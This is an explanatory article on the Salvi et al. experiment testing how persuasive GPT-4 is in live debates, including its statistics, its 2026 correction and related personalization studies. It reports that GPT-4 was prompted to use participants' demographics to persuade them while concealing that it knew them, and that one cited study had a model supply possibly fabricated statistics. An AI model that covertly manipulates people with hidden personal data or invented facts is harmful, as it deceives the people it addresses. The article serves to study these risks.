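# The Salvi et al. experiment on how persuasive GPT-4 is in debates with people

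## How the debates were run

The Salvi et al. experiment was a randomized study of persuasion in which 900 people in the United States each held a ten-minute written debate with either another person or GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that OpenAI released in 2023. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that people whose GPT-4 opponent had six basic facts about them ended up agreeing with their opponent more than people who debated a human. Their odds of higher agreement (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were 81.2% greater. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did better with the six facts than without them, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that this claim rested on a calculation error and that the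 difference is not statistically significant.

Salvi et al. tested how persuasive an LLM is when the other side can answer back. Earlier experiments had mostly compared single written messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran typical ones in November and December 2022. People rated a policy, such as an assault weapons ban, before and after reading one message. Some read a text by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, some a text by a layperson, and some a neutral text on another subject. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 each participant's demographic and political details so that it could write a 200-word message for that person, but participants still only read the message and could not reply.

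Salvi and colleagues thought live debate was the case that matters in practice because commercial chatbots hold conversations. Robert West, a member of the team who heads the Data Science Lab at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, warned in EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* that people may talk to a chatbot online without knowing it, and that the chatbot could tailor false or misleading arguments to them. The team also wanted to see how much personal information about opponents helped the model persuade them. The six facts were a limited substitute for what a model might learn from someone's social media. Other groups have since studied live contests, including Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who tested AI systems against championship debaters and professional canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

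### One participant's path

Participants joined through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and used a web platform that the researchers had built for real-time exchanges. They first completed a short survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the platform randomly assigned each participant who had finished the survey a condition, an opponent, a debate question and a side (PRO or CON).

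Each debate began with a one-minute screening stage. Participants saw the question, for example "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", and rated their agreement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They also marked how much they had thought about it before. They did not yet know which side they would argue, so the assignment could not influence their first rating.

Participants were assigned a side at random, regardless of that rating. Someone who had just given school uniforms a 1 might have to argue for them, against an opponent defending the participant's own view. Other participants were assigned the side they already agreed with.

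The debate then had three timed stages, in a format simplified from competitive academic debates. In the opening, participants had four minutes to write their main arguments, before reading any of their opponent's. In the rebuttal, they had three minutes to respond to their opponent's arguments. In the conclusion, they had three minutes to answer the opponent's rebuttal or restate their first points. The exchange was anonymous throughout.

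Afterwards, with no time limit, each participant rated the same question again from 1 to 5. They also guessed whether their opponent had been a human or an AI, and the researchers then told them the answer. Participants knew from the start that their opponent might be an AI. To keep them from spending the ten minutes trying to find out, the researchers had told them that their goal was to be as persuasive as possible, not to identify their opponent.

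The outcome is the second rating, considered together with the first. Salvi et al. recoded both ratings as agreement scores, in which a higher number always means closer to the opponent's side.

### Twelve cells, 600 debates, 900 people

The experiment had twelve conditions, covering every combination of three factors: whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent saw the participant's six survey answers, and whether the topic came from a group with low, medium or high opinion strength.

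The first two of these factors define the four conditions used in most of the results: Human–Human, Human–Human (personalized), Human–AI and Human–AI (personalized). The second word names the opponent, and "personalized" means that the opponent saw the participant's personal data. Human–Human without personal data is the baseline for the other three conditions.

Each of the twelve cells held 50 debates, for a total of 600. Half were between two people and half between a person and GPT-4, so the study needed 300 × 2 + 300 = 900 participants. The main analysis includes only 750 of them.

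| Condition | Debates | People taking part | People in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–Human (baseline) | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human–Human (personalized) | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Human–AI | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Human–AI (personalized) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 750 |

The 150 missing debaters were all in the Human–Human (personalized) condition. In each of those debates, only one person saw the other's survey answers and could use them to tailor arguments. Salvi et al. left out that person's ratings because their opponent could not tailor arguments to them, as the opponent of everyone in Human–AI (personalized) could.

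In the baseline, neither person had personal information about the other, and both are counted, so each debate gives two data points. A comparison with the baseline is therefore between 150 people and 300, while a comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal information has 150 people on each side. Because the results from two people who debated each other are not independent, the researchers adjusted their standard errors (the measure of how uncertain an estimate is).

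### GPT-4's instructions

The model was gpt-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4. For each debate, the researchers gave it the question and its side, told it that the side was assigned at random, and asked it to pretend to be taking part in an online debate. They then sent it one request per stage. The request for a rebuttal contained the human's opening, and the request for a conclusion contained the human's rebuttal.

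In every request, the researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences. They also told it to be concise, to leave out greetings such as "Ladies and gentlemen", since there was no audience, and not to address the opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. Human debaters had only a time limit, and they wrote more.

In the Human–AI (personalized) condition, the prompt for the opening also listed the participant's gender, age, race, education, employment status and political orientation, with "important!" beside the last. GPT-4 was instructed to "astutely use this information to craft arguments" that would be more likely to convince this opponent. It was also told never to mention these characteristics or reveal that it knew them, so any tailoring had to come from which points it made and how it framed them.

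That passage was the only personalization on the AI side. The prompt included no advice on which arguments suit which kinds of people, and Salvi et al. describe it as extremely simple. They suspect that more elaborate prompts, or data on personality and moral outlook, would have a stronger effect, but they tested neither.

Nobody can now repeat the study in the ordinary way with the same model, gpt-4-0613. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is withdrawing, gave 23 October 2026 as the model's shutdown date, and by November OpenAI no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown.

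### The thirty questions

Salvi et al. began with 60 candidate propositions from various online sources, looking for ones that were broad, easy to understand and debate, and reasonably divisive. They then asked 60 US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to judge how far they agreed with each proposition, how much they knew about the subject, and how debatable it was. The researchers dropped the 10 propositions on which opinion was most unanimous, then the 20 least debatable of the remaining 50.

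That left 30 questions, which Salvi et al. sorted into three groups of ten by opinion strength. Opinion strength is how far people's answers are, on average, from the neutral midpoint of the scale.

- **Low:** whether the penny should stay in circulation, whether felons should regain the right to vote, whether abortion should be legal, whether the death penalty should be legal.
- **Medium:** whether the US should send military aid to Ukraine, whether public college should be free, whether scientists should use animals in research.
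- **High:** whether students should have to wear school uniforms, whether every citizen should receive a basic income, whether artificial intelligence is good for society.

Each question was debated five times in each of the four conditions, 20 times in all, so no condition could look more persuasive simply because its questions were easier.

The sorting into groups is less convincing. Strength is supposed to reflect how controversial a topic is and how hard it is to sway people on it, yet abortion and the death penalty are in the low group while school uniforms are in the high one. The ratings also came from only sixty people. Salvi et al. checked the groups against the opinions participants gave before debating, using the data they had in early 2024, and found that the two correlated very poorly. It would therefore be a stretch to read differences between the three groups, each a list of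 ten questions, as differences between mild and firm opinions.

### Recruitment and exclusions

Participants were recruited on Prolific from December 2023 to April 2024. They had to be adults located in the United States, because most of the questions concern American politics. Each could take part only once and received €2.50 (about $3.15) for a task with a median length of 16 minutes, or roughly $11.80 an hour.

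The final sample was 49.6% male and 47.7% female, with 2.7% giving another answer. Participants were fairly young, with about 69% under 45 and fewer than 5% aged 65 or older. The authors did not calculate in advance how many people they would need to detect an effect of a given size, and instead note that their sample is similar to those in earlier publications.

If participants had asked ChatGPT to write their arguments, the Human–Human debates would no longer have been between humans. Salvi et al. warned participants that using an LLM would lead to exclusion, then checked every debate by hand. They removed 20 debates in which at least one person showed clear signs of LLM use or plagiarism, such as an unrealistic number of words per minute or the standard ChatGPT style. They removed another 13 because someone had left answers empty, incomplete, nonsensical or only a few words long. They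 recruited replacements from Prolific, and the 900 participants reported do not include anyone from the rejected debates.

The researchers were not blind to the conditions when they collected and analyzed the data, so knowing a debate's condition could have influenced whether they excluded it. They excluded only 33 of 633 debates, so this probably had little effect on the results. They may also have missed some participants who used LLMs, since checks of writing style and typing speed detect only careless use.

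### The registered plan and the preprint

Salvi et al. filed a preregistration, a dated public record of the planned design and analysis, on 18 December 2023. It included nine of the twelve cells: Human–Human, Human–AI and Human–AI (personalized), each with the three groups of topics. It listed Human–Human (personalized) only as an extra, to be run on a sample of topics if resources allowed.

Salvi et al. ran the extra condition in full, with all 30 topics and as many debates as the other conditions, and redescribed the 3 × 3 design as 2 × 2 × 3. This was a mild departure from the plan, because they had announced the extra condition as a possibility and had planned the comparison behind the main finding, personalized GPT-4 against the human baseline, from the start. They also report the analysis by the original 3 × 3 plan, and its results are consistent with those in the main text.

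Two versions of the figures are in circulation because of this late addition. When the authors posted a preprint (a version of the paper made public before journal review) in March 2024, Human–Human (personalized) was still unfinished, and the study had 820 participants. The missing 80 correspond to 40 debates between two people. Adding them barely changed the main result. Accounts based on the preprint, such as EPFL's, give an increase in odds of 81.7%, while the journal article gives 81.2%.

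## What "more persuasive" means in the results

Salvi and colleagues measured persuasion only by how each participant rated the debate question before and after the debate. No judge scored the debates or named a winner. "More persuasive" means that people in one condition ended closer to their opponent's side than people in another condition who had started from the same point.

### From rating to agreement score

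Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings into agreement with the opponent. Someone arguing CON faces an opponent who argues PRO, so a high rating already means agreement with the opponent, and the researchers left it unchanged. For someone arguing PRO, they replaced the rating A with 6 − A, which turns 1 into 5 and 2 into 4 and leaves the neutral 3 as it was.

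Suppose a participant has to argue against a basic income and rates the idea 2 before the debate and 4 after it. The agreement scores are also 2 and 4, a move of two points toward the opponent. If another participant has to argue for school uniforms and gives the same ratings, the agreement scores are 4 and 2, a move of two points away from the opponent.

The 2025 version of the article misprints this definition. In several places it has the symbol for the second rating where the symbol for the first belongs, so the second rating seems to be compared with itself. Salvi and colleagues fixed this in their 2026 correction.

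### Why the main result is an odds ratio

The researchers averaged the changes from the first rating to the second only as a side calculation, because the ratings are ordinal, meaning that their order is known but the distances between them are not. Going from "neutral" to 4 may take a bigger change of mind than going from 4 to 5, but an average counts both as one point. Earlier methodological work had found that treating ordinal answers as plain numbers can lead to systematic errors.

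They used a partial proportional odds model instead. A five-point scale has four cut points: between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and so on. At each cut point a, a participant has some odds of finishing above it, and the model describes those odds as follows:

log odds(final score above a) = c(a) + d(a, starting score) + b(condition)

The term c sets the general level at each cut point, and d adjusts for where the participant started. The term b is the effect of the condition. It is the same at all four cut points, which is what "proportional odds" means, so a single number can describe each condition. For personalized GPT-4, b is about 0.594. Raising e to that power gives an odds ratio of 1.812, or an 81.2% increase in the odds.

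The model is only "partially" proportional because it allows the effect of the starting score to differ from one cut point to the next. The study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reports tests of whether effects varied in this way. The effect of the starting score clearly did. The effects of the three conditions did not vary significantly, although Human–Human (personalized) came close (P = 0.06).

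### The three comparisons with human debaters

Each condition has its own comparison with the baseline, in which two people debated without personal data.

| Condition | Change in odds of a higher final score | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–AI (personalized) | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| Human–AI | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human–Human (personalized) | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

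Only the first comparison is statistically significant. Converted from odds to percentages, the preprint's coefficients imply that, with starting scores averaged out, about 25% of baseline participants would finish above the midpoint, on the opponent's side of the question. The odds ratio of 1.812 for personalized GPT-4 raises that to about 38%, and the ends of the confidence interval correspond to about 30% and 46%. (These percentages are calculated from the published coefficients, not reported in the preprint.) The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest to a very large advantage for personalized GPT-4.

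The other two results are inconclusive. Salvi and colleagues accurately report in their results section that there is insufficient evidence of a difference from the baseline. But in their discussion, they describe GPT-4 without personal data as "on par" with human opponents, and an interval from −16.2% to +77.3% is too wide to establish that. GPT-4 without the data may have been slightly worse than people, or nearly as far ahead of them as the estimate for personalized GPT-4. Similarly, people who had their opponent's data may have done somewhat worse or somewhat better than people without it.

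The 2026 correction, which concerned GPT-4 with and without personal data, changed none of these three comparisons.

Chance differences between the people assigned to each condition do not seem to explain the main result. When the researchers added all six survey answers to the model in the preprint, the coefficient for personalized GPT-4 fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. One of the 25 demographic coefficients in that version was significant, with Republicans having 60% higher odds than Democrats of a higher final score (P = 0.02). About one in 25 would be significant by chance alone, so this is weak evidence that Republicans are easier to persuade.

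### How far people moved

In the side calculation with averages, debating personalized GPT-4 shifted people an extra 0.36 points toward their opponent on the 1-to-5 scale, compared with the baseline (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.60). With an average shift of that size, who their opponent was cannot have changed most people's ratings much. The average could come from about one person in three moving one point further than they otherwise would have.

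In the preprint, participants moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent after debates between two people without personal data, and 0.14 points toward their opponent after debates with personalized GPT-4. About three-fifths of the gap between the two conditions therefore comes from participants moving away from human opponents. The 0.14-point shift is small next to the spread of individual changes (a standard deviation of 1.18). With 150 people, its rough 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.33, so it is unclear whether participants moved toward personalized GPT-4 on average.

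Salvi and colleagues call the drift a backfire reaction and found it in every condition except Human–AI (personalized). In the preprint, they suggest that their setup partly caused it, because participants wrote their opening arguments before reading their opponent's and may have persuaded themselves in the process. They also cite earlier studies in which people became more set in their opinions after expressing them or meeting disagreement.

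Because the researchers assigned sides at random, "hardening" is not quite the right word for moving away from the opponent. Suppose a participant strongly opposed school uniforms, had to argue for them, and ended up a little less opposed. That also counts as moving away from the opponent, even though the participant's original view softened.

The experiment had no group that rated a question twice without debating it, so the average shift without an opponent is unknown. If writing arguments pulled everyone toward their own side by about the same amount, GPT-4's arguments had to overcome that pull, and the whole 0.36 points would be its persuasive advantage. This self-persuasion explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

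### Where the 64.4% comes from

The paper's abstract restates the main result in a form meant to be more intuitive: when the AI and the human were not equally persuasive, personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Each participant debated once, against one opponent, so a human and GPT-4 never both tried to persuade the same person. The 64.4% therefore cannot be a count of debates, although it sounds like one.

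The 64.4% figure is the odds ratio in another form: 1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 0.644. It describes a comparison between two participants with the same starting score, one picked at random from the personalized GPT-4 condition and one from the baseline, to see which finished closer to their opponent's side. If the final answer could only be "agree" or "disagree", many of these pairs would be tied. In exactly 64.4% of the rest, the participant who had debated GPT-4 would be the one who agreed with the opponent.

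On a five-point scale, the conversion is exact only for one cut point at a time. For instance, if exactly one of the two people finished above the midpoint, there is a 64.4% chance that it was the one who had debated GPT-4. Comparing the two scores directly gives a slightly lower number, because the scores can differ even when both are on the same side of a given cut point.

The preprint's coefficients can be used to calculate how much lower. Its four intercepts (−1.72, −0.44, 1.10 and 2.38) imply that about 15%, 24%, 36%, 17% and 8% of baseline participants would finish with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Lowering each intercept by 0.594, the logarithm of 1.812, gives about 9%, 17%, 36%, 23% and 14% for personalized GPT-4. If one person is drawn from each group, the one who debated GPT-4 has the higher score in 47% of pairs and the lower score in 29%, and the two are tied in 24%. Without the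 ties, the person who debated GPT-4 has the higher score in about 62% of pairs. This too is a calculation from the published coefficients, not a result reported in the preprint.

A formula derived by the statisticians De Neve, Thas and Gerds gives a similar answer. *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model* (Harrell, 2022) uses it to convert an odds ratio r from this kind of model into the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. On a scale fine enough to have no ties, that chance is r(r − log r − 1) / (r − 1)², which is about 60% for an odds ratio of 1.812. The baseline for all of these numbers is 50%, the result if the opponent had made no difference. The paper's 64.4% is at the high end, but only by a few points, and its main fault is wording that suggests a count of real contests.

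### How others reported the numbers

Several accounts, including one from the journal's own publisher, turned the two headline figures into claims that the experiment does not support. In the press release printed in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, Springer Nature wrote that LLMs were more persuasive than humans "64% of the time", and two paragraphs later that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive". The first phrase omits the ties but is otherwise close to the paper. The second misstates a share of comparisons as the size of an effect. The average shifts cannot provide such a percentage either, because people who debated humans moved away from their opponents' positions on average, which makes the baseline negative.

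Ticong (2025) wrongly presents the 64.4% figure as a win rate in *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’: AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*. GPT-4's opponent in each debate was the person whose opinion the researchers were measuring, and a participant who gave the same rating before and after had not lost. GPT-4 had no opinion score that could have shown it losing. The headline also omits that the figure applies only to the condition in which GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent.

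The 81.2% figure has been misreported in a different way, as an increase in probability rather than in odds. Ticong wrote that GPT-4 with personal data was "81% more likely to shift opinions". Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) made the same mistake in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, where they described the preprint's figure as an "81.7% higher chance" of increasing a user's agreement.

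Odds and chances are different quantities, and their values are close only when the event is rare. In the example above, the chance of finishing above the midpoint rose from 25% to 38%, making it about 50% more likely. At the lowest cut point, the same odds ratio corresponds to a much smaller increase, from about 85% to 91%, in the chance of finishing with a score of at least 2.

These descriptions also get the outcome wrong. The model estimates where people finished, given where they started, and someone whose agreement fell from 5 to 4 still has a high final score. The preprint's abstract adds to the confusion by referring to higher odds of "increased agreement". Salvi and colleagues separately analyzed whether people changed their rating at all. The odds of any change were about 52% higher with personalized GPT-4 than in the baseline (P = 0.04), but this includes moves away from the opponent's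 position as well as toward it.

### Results by strength of opinion

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each of the three groups of topics. In the low and medium groups, the advantage of personalized GPT-4 over the baseline remained strong. In the high group it was +64.2%, with a confidence interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). The other two conditions did not differ significantly from the baseline in any group.

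The results do not show that GPT-4 is less able to move people on firm convictions than on matters they care little about. Each group contains a third of the data, 250 people, of whom only 50 debated personalized GPT-4. The estimate for the high group misses the significance threshold, but in a group this small that is not evidence of a smaller effect than elsewhere. The estimate is still large, and its interval contains the overall figure of +81.2% as well as values more than twice as high.

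The answer also depends on the analysis. When Salvi and colleagues followed their preregistered 3 × 3 plan, personalized GPT-4 had a strong and significant effect in all three groups, including the high one.

Even a clear difference between the topic groups would be hard to interpret, because the groups matched participants' own strength of opinion so poorly. This may be partly because only 20 of the Mechanical Turk workers rated each question, so two or three people with unusually firm views could move a topic from one group to another.

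The rating each participant gave before debating is a better guide to the role of firm opinions. The preprint includes it in an analysis of who changed their rating at all. People who started with a moderate view (2 or 4) had 73.3% higher odds of changing than people who started neutral. People who started at either end of the scale did not differ significantly from the neutral ones (P = 0.97). Knowledge of the topic mattered more. Each extra point in the Mechanical Turk workers' average knowledge of a question went with 72.9% lower odds that a participant would change their rating on it.

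This analysis suggests that people with strong views changed their ratings less often than people with moderate ones. It has its own weakness, because someone who starts at 1 or 5 can move in only one direction, while everyone else can move in two. It also pools all four conditions, so it does not test whether GPT-4's advantage over human debaters shrinks when the participant holds a strong view.

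## Whether personal information made the difference

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal information with people who had none. Both the kind of opponent and what the opponent knew differed, so the figure does not measure how much the information contributed. Researchers often cite it as though it does. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) described LLMs as about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, still gives 81.2% as the gain from personalization.

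The experiment bears on three separate claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the data is more persuasive than people without it | Human–AI (personalized) against Human–Human | 1.81 (1.26 to 2.61) |
| The data make GPT-4 more persuasive | Human–AI (personalized) against Human–AI | 1.49 (0.97 to 2.28) |
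| GPT-4 gains more from the data than people do | GPT-4's gain from the data against people's gain | about 1.76 (about 1.0 to 3.1) |

Salvi and colleagues published the figures in the top two rows. The bottom row is a rough calculation from their published intervals, explained below. Only the comparison with people who had no personal information has an interval clearly above 1.

### The correction of September 2026

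In the 2025 article, Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 with personal information was also significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04). They wrote that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed "both non-personalized GPT-4 and human-based microtargeting". On 3 September 2026, they reported that the P value came from a calculation error. When they reran the analysis with the correct reference category (the condition the others are compared with), P was 0.0678. The odds of a higher final score were 48.7% greater with personal information than without it, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%.

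The estimate agrees with the figures from 2025, in which the odds ratio against the human baseline was 1.812 for personalized GPT-4 and 1.219 for GPT-4 without personal information. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.487. The error therefore affected how certain the difference was but didn't change its size.

Readers could have spotted the problem in 2025 from the published results. The comparison between the two GPT-4 conditions involves fewer people than the comparisons with the larger baseline group, so its standard error should be about 15% larger. Applying this larger standard error to the published intervals gives a P value of about 0.07 rather than 0.04.

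In the corrected results section, Salvi and colleagues attribute the non-significant result to limited statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. They write that they "cannot conclusively establish from this comparison alone" that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage. In their discussion, they originally called the effect of personalization "particularly remarkable", but they now advise caution about crediting the advantage only to personalization, because GPT-4's general persuasive ability may also explain it.

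The revision is incomplete. Salvi and colleagues still call "the effect" particularly remarkable without making clear which effect they mean, and they kept the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans. They also listed no change to a later passage of the original discussion, in which they ask why debates with personalized GPT-4 were "significantly more effective" than debates with GPT-4 without personal information. Their corrected figures show no significant difference between the two.

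### What a P value of 0.07 leaves open

Only a direct comparison of the two GPT-4 conditions can test whether personal information made a difference, and Salvi and colleagues had to correct that comparison. GPT-4 beat the human baseline significantly with the information and not without it, but that could happen even if the information had no effect. A true advantage of 50% in both conditions would fit inside both published intervals, and with samples of this size, one estimate could then land above the significance threshold and the other below it by chance.

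The corrected result also does not show that personal information made no difference. In the illustration used earlier, about 25% of baseline participants finish on their opponent's side of the midpoint. The published odds ratios would raise that to about 29% for GPT-4 without personal information and 38% with it. If the 29% is held fixed, the ends of the new confidence interval correspond to about 28% and 48% with personal information. The experiment is therefore compatible with no benefit and with a very large one. The evidence was not strong before the correction, and the change in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 weakens it only slightly.

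Salvi and colleagues are right that the study had little power for this comparison. If the true gain were 48.7%, a study would need about 350 people in each GPT-4 condition, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and theirs had 150. Low power helps explain why we don't know whether the effect exists, but it isn't evidence that it does. A study this small would sometimes produce a gap of this size even if the personal information had no effect.

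### Whether GPT-4 used the data better than people did

This claim requires GPT-4 to have gained more from the six facts than human debaters did. Salvi and colleagues did not report a test of this in the article or the correction, but their published figures allow a rough one.

GPT-4's odds ratio for having its opponent's data was 1.487. For people it was 0.843, so those who had the data did slightly worse than those who did not. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 1.76, which measures how much more the data helped GPT-4 than people. The two estimates come from different participants, so their errors are roughly independent. Their standard errors on the logarithmic scale are about 0.22 and 0.19, which combine to 0.29. This gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.1 and a P value close to 0.05.

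This result is suggestive, but it is too close to the threshold for a rough calculation to settle the question. It also depends heavily on how poorly people with the personal information did. Salvi and colleagues point out that these participants had to read and use the information within the same time limits as everyone else. If the extra reading left them less time to write, the ratio partly reflects how fast people can read and type.

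There is stronger evidence that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people with the same data. The odds ratio is 1.812 / 0.843, or about 2.15, and a similar rough calculation gives an interval from 1.4 to 3.3. But GPT-4 could have been more persuasive because it was the better debater, without using the data at all.

### Looking for the tailoring in the text

If GPT-4 used the six facts, its arguments should differ between the two conditions. Salvi and colleagues looked for differences using a standard readability formula and LIWC-22, a program that counts words in various linguistic and psychological categories.

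GPT-4's writing had more markers of logical and analytical thinking, while people wrote longer texts that were easier to read and used "I" and "you" more. In further analyses, GPT-4 relied on reasoning and factual knowledge, and people more often told stories, expressed support and trust, or appealed to what they had in common with their opponent. Some of these differences come from the prompt's limits on length and on addressing the opponent.

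The same measures had very similar distributions for GPT-4 with and without the personal data, and likewise for people. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 used the data to choose which issues to raise, without changing its style. For example, a debater defending a basic income might stress security between jobs to someone unemployed and less bureaucracy to a conservative, and counting analytical words would not distinguish the two arguments.

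The guess is reasonable, since the researchers had told GPT-4 to hide the information it had about its opponent. But it is untested, and the difference it was meant to explain is not statistically significant in the corrected analysis. Salvi and colleagues have published the debates, so other researchers could code the points raised in each one and check whether they vary with the opponent's characteristics. If they do, that would show only that GPT-4 tailored its arguments, not that the tailoring persuaded anyone.

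### Tests with single messages

Pooled evidence is of little help here because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) includes only one study that explicitly implemented personalization. Individual experiments that compare personalized with generic AI messages are more informative.

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a much larger test than Salvi and colleagues, with 8,587 people in the United States. GPT-4 wrote each message on one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO, or renewable energy. Some participants read a generic message, some a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, and some a message tailored to false attributes. Compared with a control group that read nothing, generic messages raised support by 6.20 percentage points, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12.

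The difference between generic and correctly tailored messages was not significant (P = 0.226). That P value implies an interval for the effect of tailoring from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. On two issues, tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than generic ones. They moved people by 7.29 points rather than 11.94 on China sanctions, and by 5.62 rather than 8.37 on NATO. Giving GPT-4 more personal attributes did not significantly increase persuasion either.

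The false attributes help check whether GPT-4 tailored its messages at all. On NATO, messages tailored to correct attributes worked far better than those tailored to false ones (5.62 against 0.96 points), so the content of the profile evidently mattered there. Yet the generic message did better than both. An accurate profile may keep a tailored message from suiting its reader badly without making it any better than a generic one.

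Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalized persuasion, argued in a published letter against reading too much into this result. They said that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, and that rich psychological characteristics would work better than simple demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their experiment did not show AI personalization to be ineffective, only that it was not guaranteed to help. They rejected the point about demographics, arguing that party, race, age and gender have a large influence on political attitudes and that campaigns actually have access to such data.

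The objection makes it harder to explain why Salvi and colleagues got a more favorable estimate. Five of their six facts about each participant are among the ten attributes that Hackenburg and Margetts used, and the sixth, employment status, is similar to another of the ten, occupation. If demographics contain too little information to help GPT-4 write a message, it isn't obvious why they would help it in a debate.

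Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found evidence that psychological data can help AI persuade people, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, they had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and appeals to suit traits such as extraversion or a strong sense of loyalty. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were significant. However, most of these tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that participants may therefore have preferred the matching message because it was good or because the mismatched one was off-putting.

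Their last study did include generic advertisements. The researchers had measured the personalities of 297 people months before, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement based on their most pronounced trait. Among people rating their first advertisement for a weekend in Rome, those who saw a personalized one rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, neither difference was significant. This is some evidence that personality data can improve an advertisement, but weak evidence about debates on abortion or military aid, because finding an advertisement persuasive is different from changing one's position on a political question.

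Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured behavior, though with very small sums. Participants in two preregistered experiments (658 and 642 people) read short charity appeals written by people and GPT-4.5, and could donate some of a $0.10 bonus. The writers tailored some appeals to a reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Caffier and colleagues found that personalization helped in the second experiment but not in the first, where appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse.

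### Tests with conversations

Studies that have given models personal data in conversations do not support a large effect on persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested that such data might be more useful in a conversation than in a single message, because the model can adapt to what the other person writes.

Timm and colleagues came closest to the format Salvi and colleagues used. Their 33 participants debated GPT-4o-mini in three stages, defending the side they already favored unless they were neutral. Participants moved an average of 0.48 points toward the model's side on a seven-point scale when it had their demographics and personality scores, and 0.78 points when it had no special instructions. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.46 points, so the results don't show which version was more persuasive. Timm and colleagues noticed that the personalized model used much of its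 replies to empathize and restate the participant's opinion, which left less room for facts.

Their most persuasive version moved people by 1.15 points. It used three copies of the model. One worked out how to appeal to the participant, another supplied statistics that could be fabricated, and the third wrote the reply. The design gives no way to tell how much of that result came from the personal data.

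The strongest evidence is from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, whose three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with an LLM about a political issue for an average of nine minutes and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers personalized the models in three ways:

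- They put the participant's initial rating, and a written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included such ratings and explanations along with nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a second model on the same kinds of data to predict which of several possible replies would persuade this participant most, and sent that reply.

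Together, these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Personalization accounted for roughly a twentieth of the average conversation's effect, which was about 9.4 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Unlike the other studies, this one was large enough to detect a benefit this small.

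*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two smaller experiments with similar results. Most of the AI treatments shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that tailoring the message or letting people talk with the AI worked better than one generic message.

Tailoring can also make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read experts' advice about flood protection in a fictional city, then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. Every assistant had the same arguments, but some explained them through the participant's work, studies or hobbies. In a neutral tone, this made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale (P = 0.03). The loss disappeared when the assistant also used praise and emojis. The result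 is only weak evidence about the choice of issues, because the researchers kept the arguments fixed. Their assistant also announced that it was drawing on the participant's background, whereas GPT-4 was instructed to conceal this.

### How far the findings conflict

The findings are less contradictory than they look. In the side calculation by Salvi and colleagues, an 81.2% increase in odds corresponded to a shift of 0.36 points on their five-point scale. At that ratio, the 0.43 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found on a 100-point scale would be an increase in odds of about 3%, which is within the corrected interval of −2.9% to +127.6%. This conversion is rough, since it assumes that equal fractions of the two scales mean the same thing, but the interval would also include a gain several times larger.

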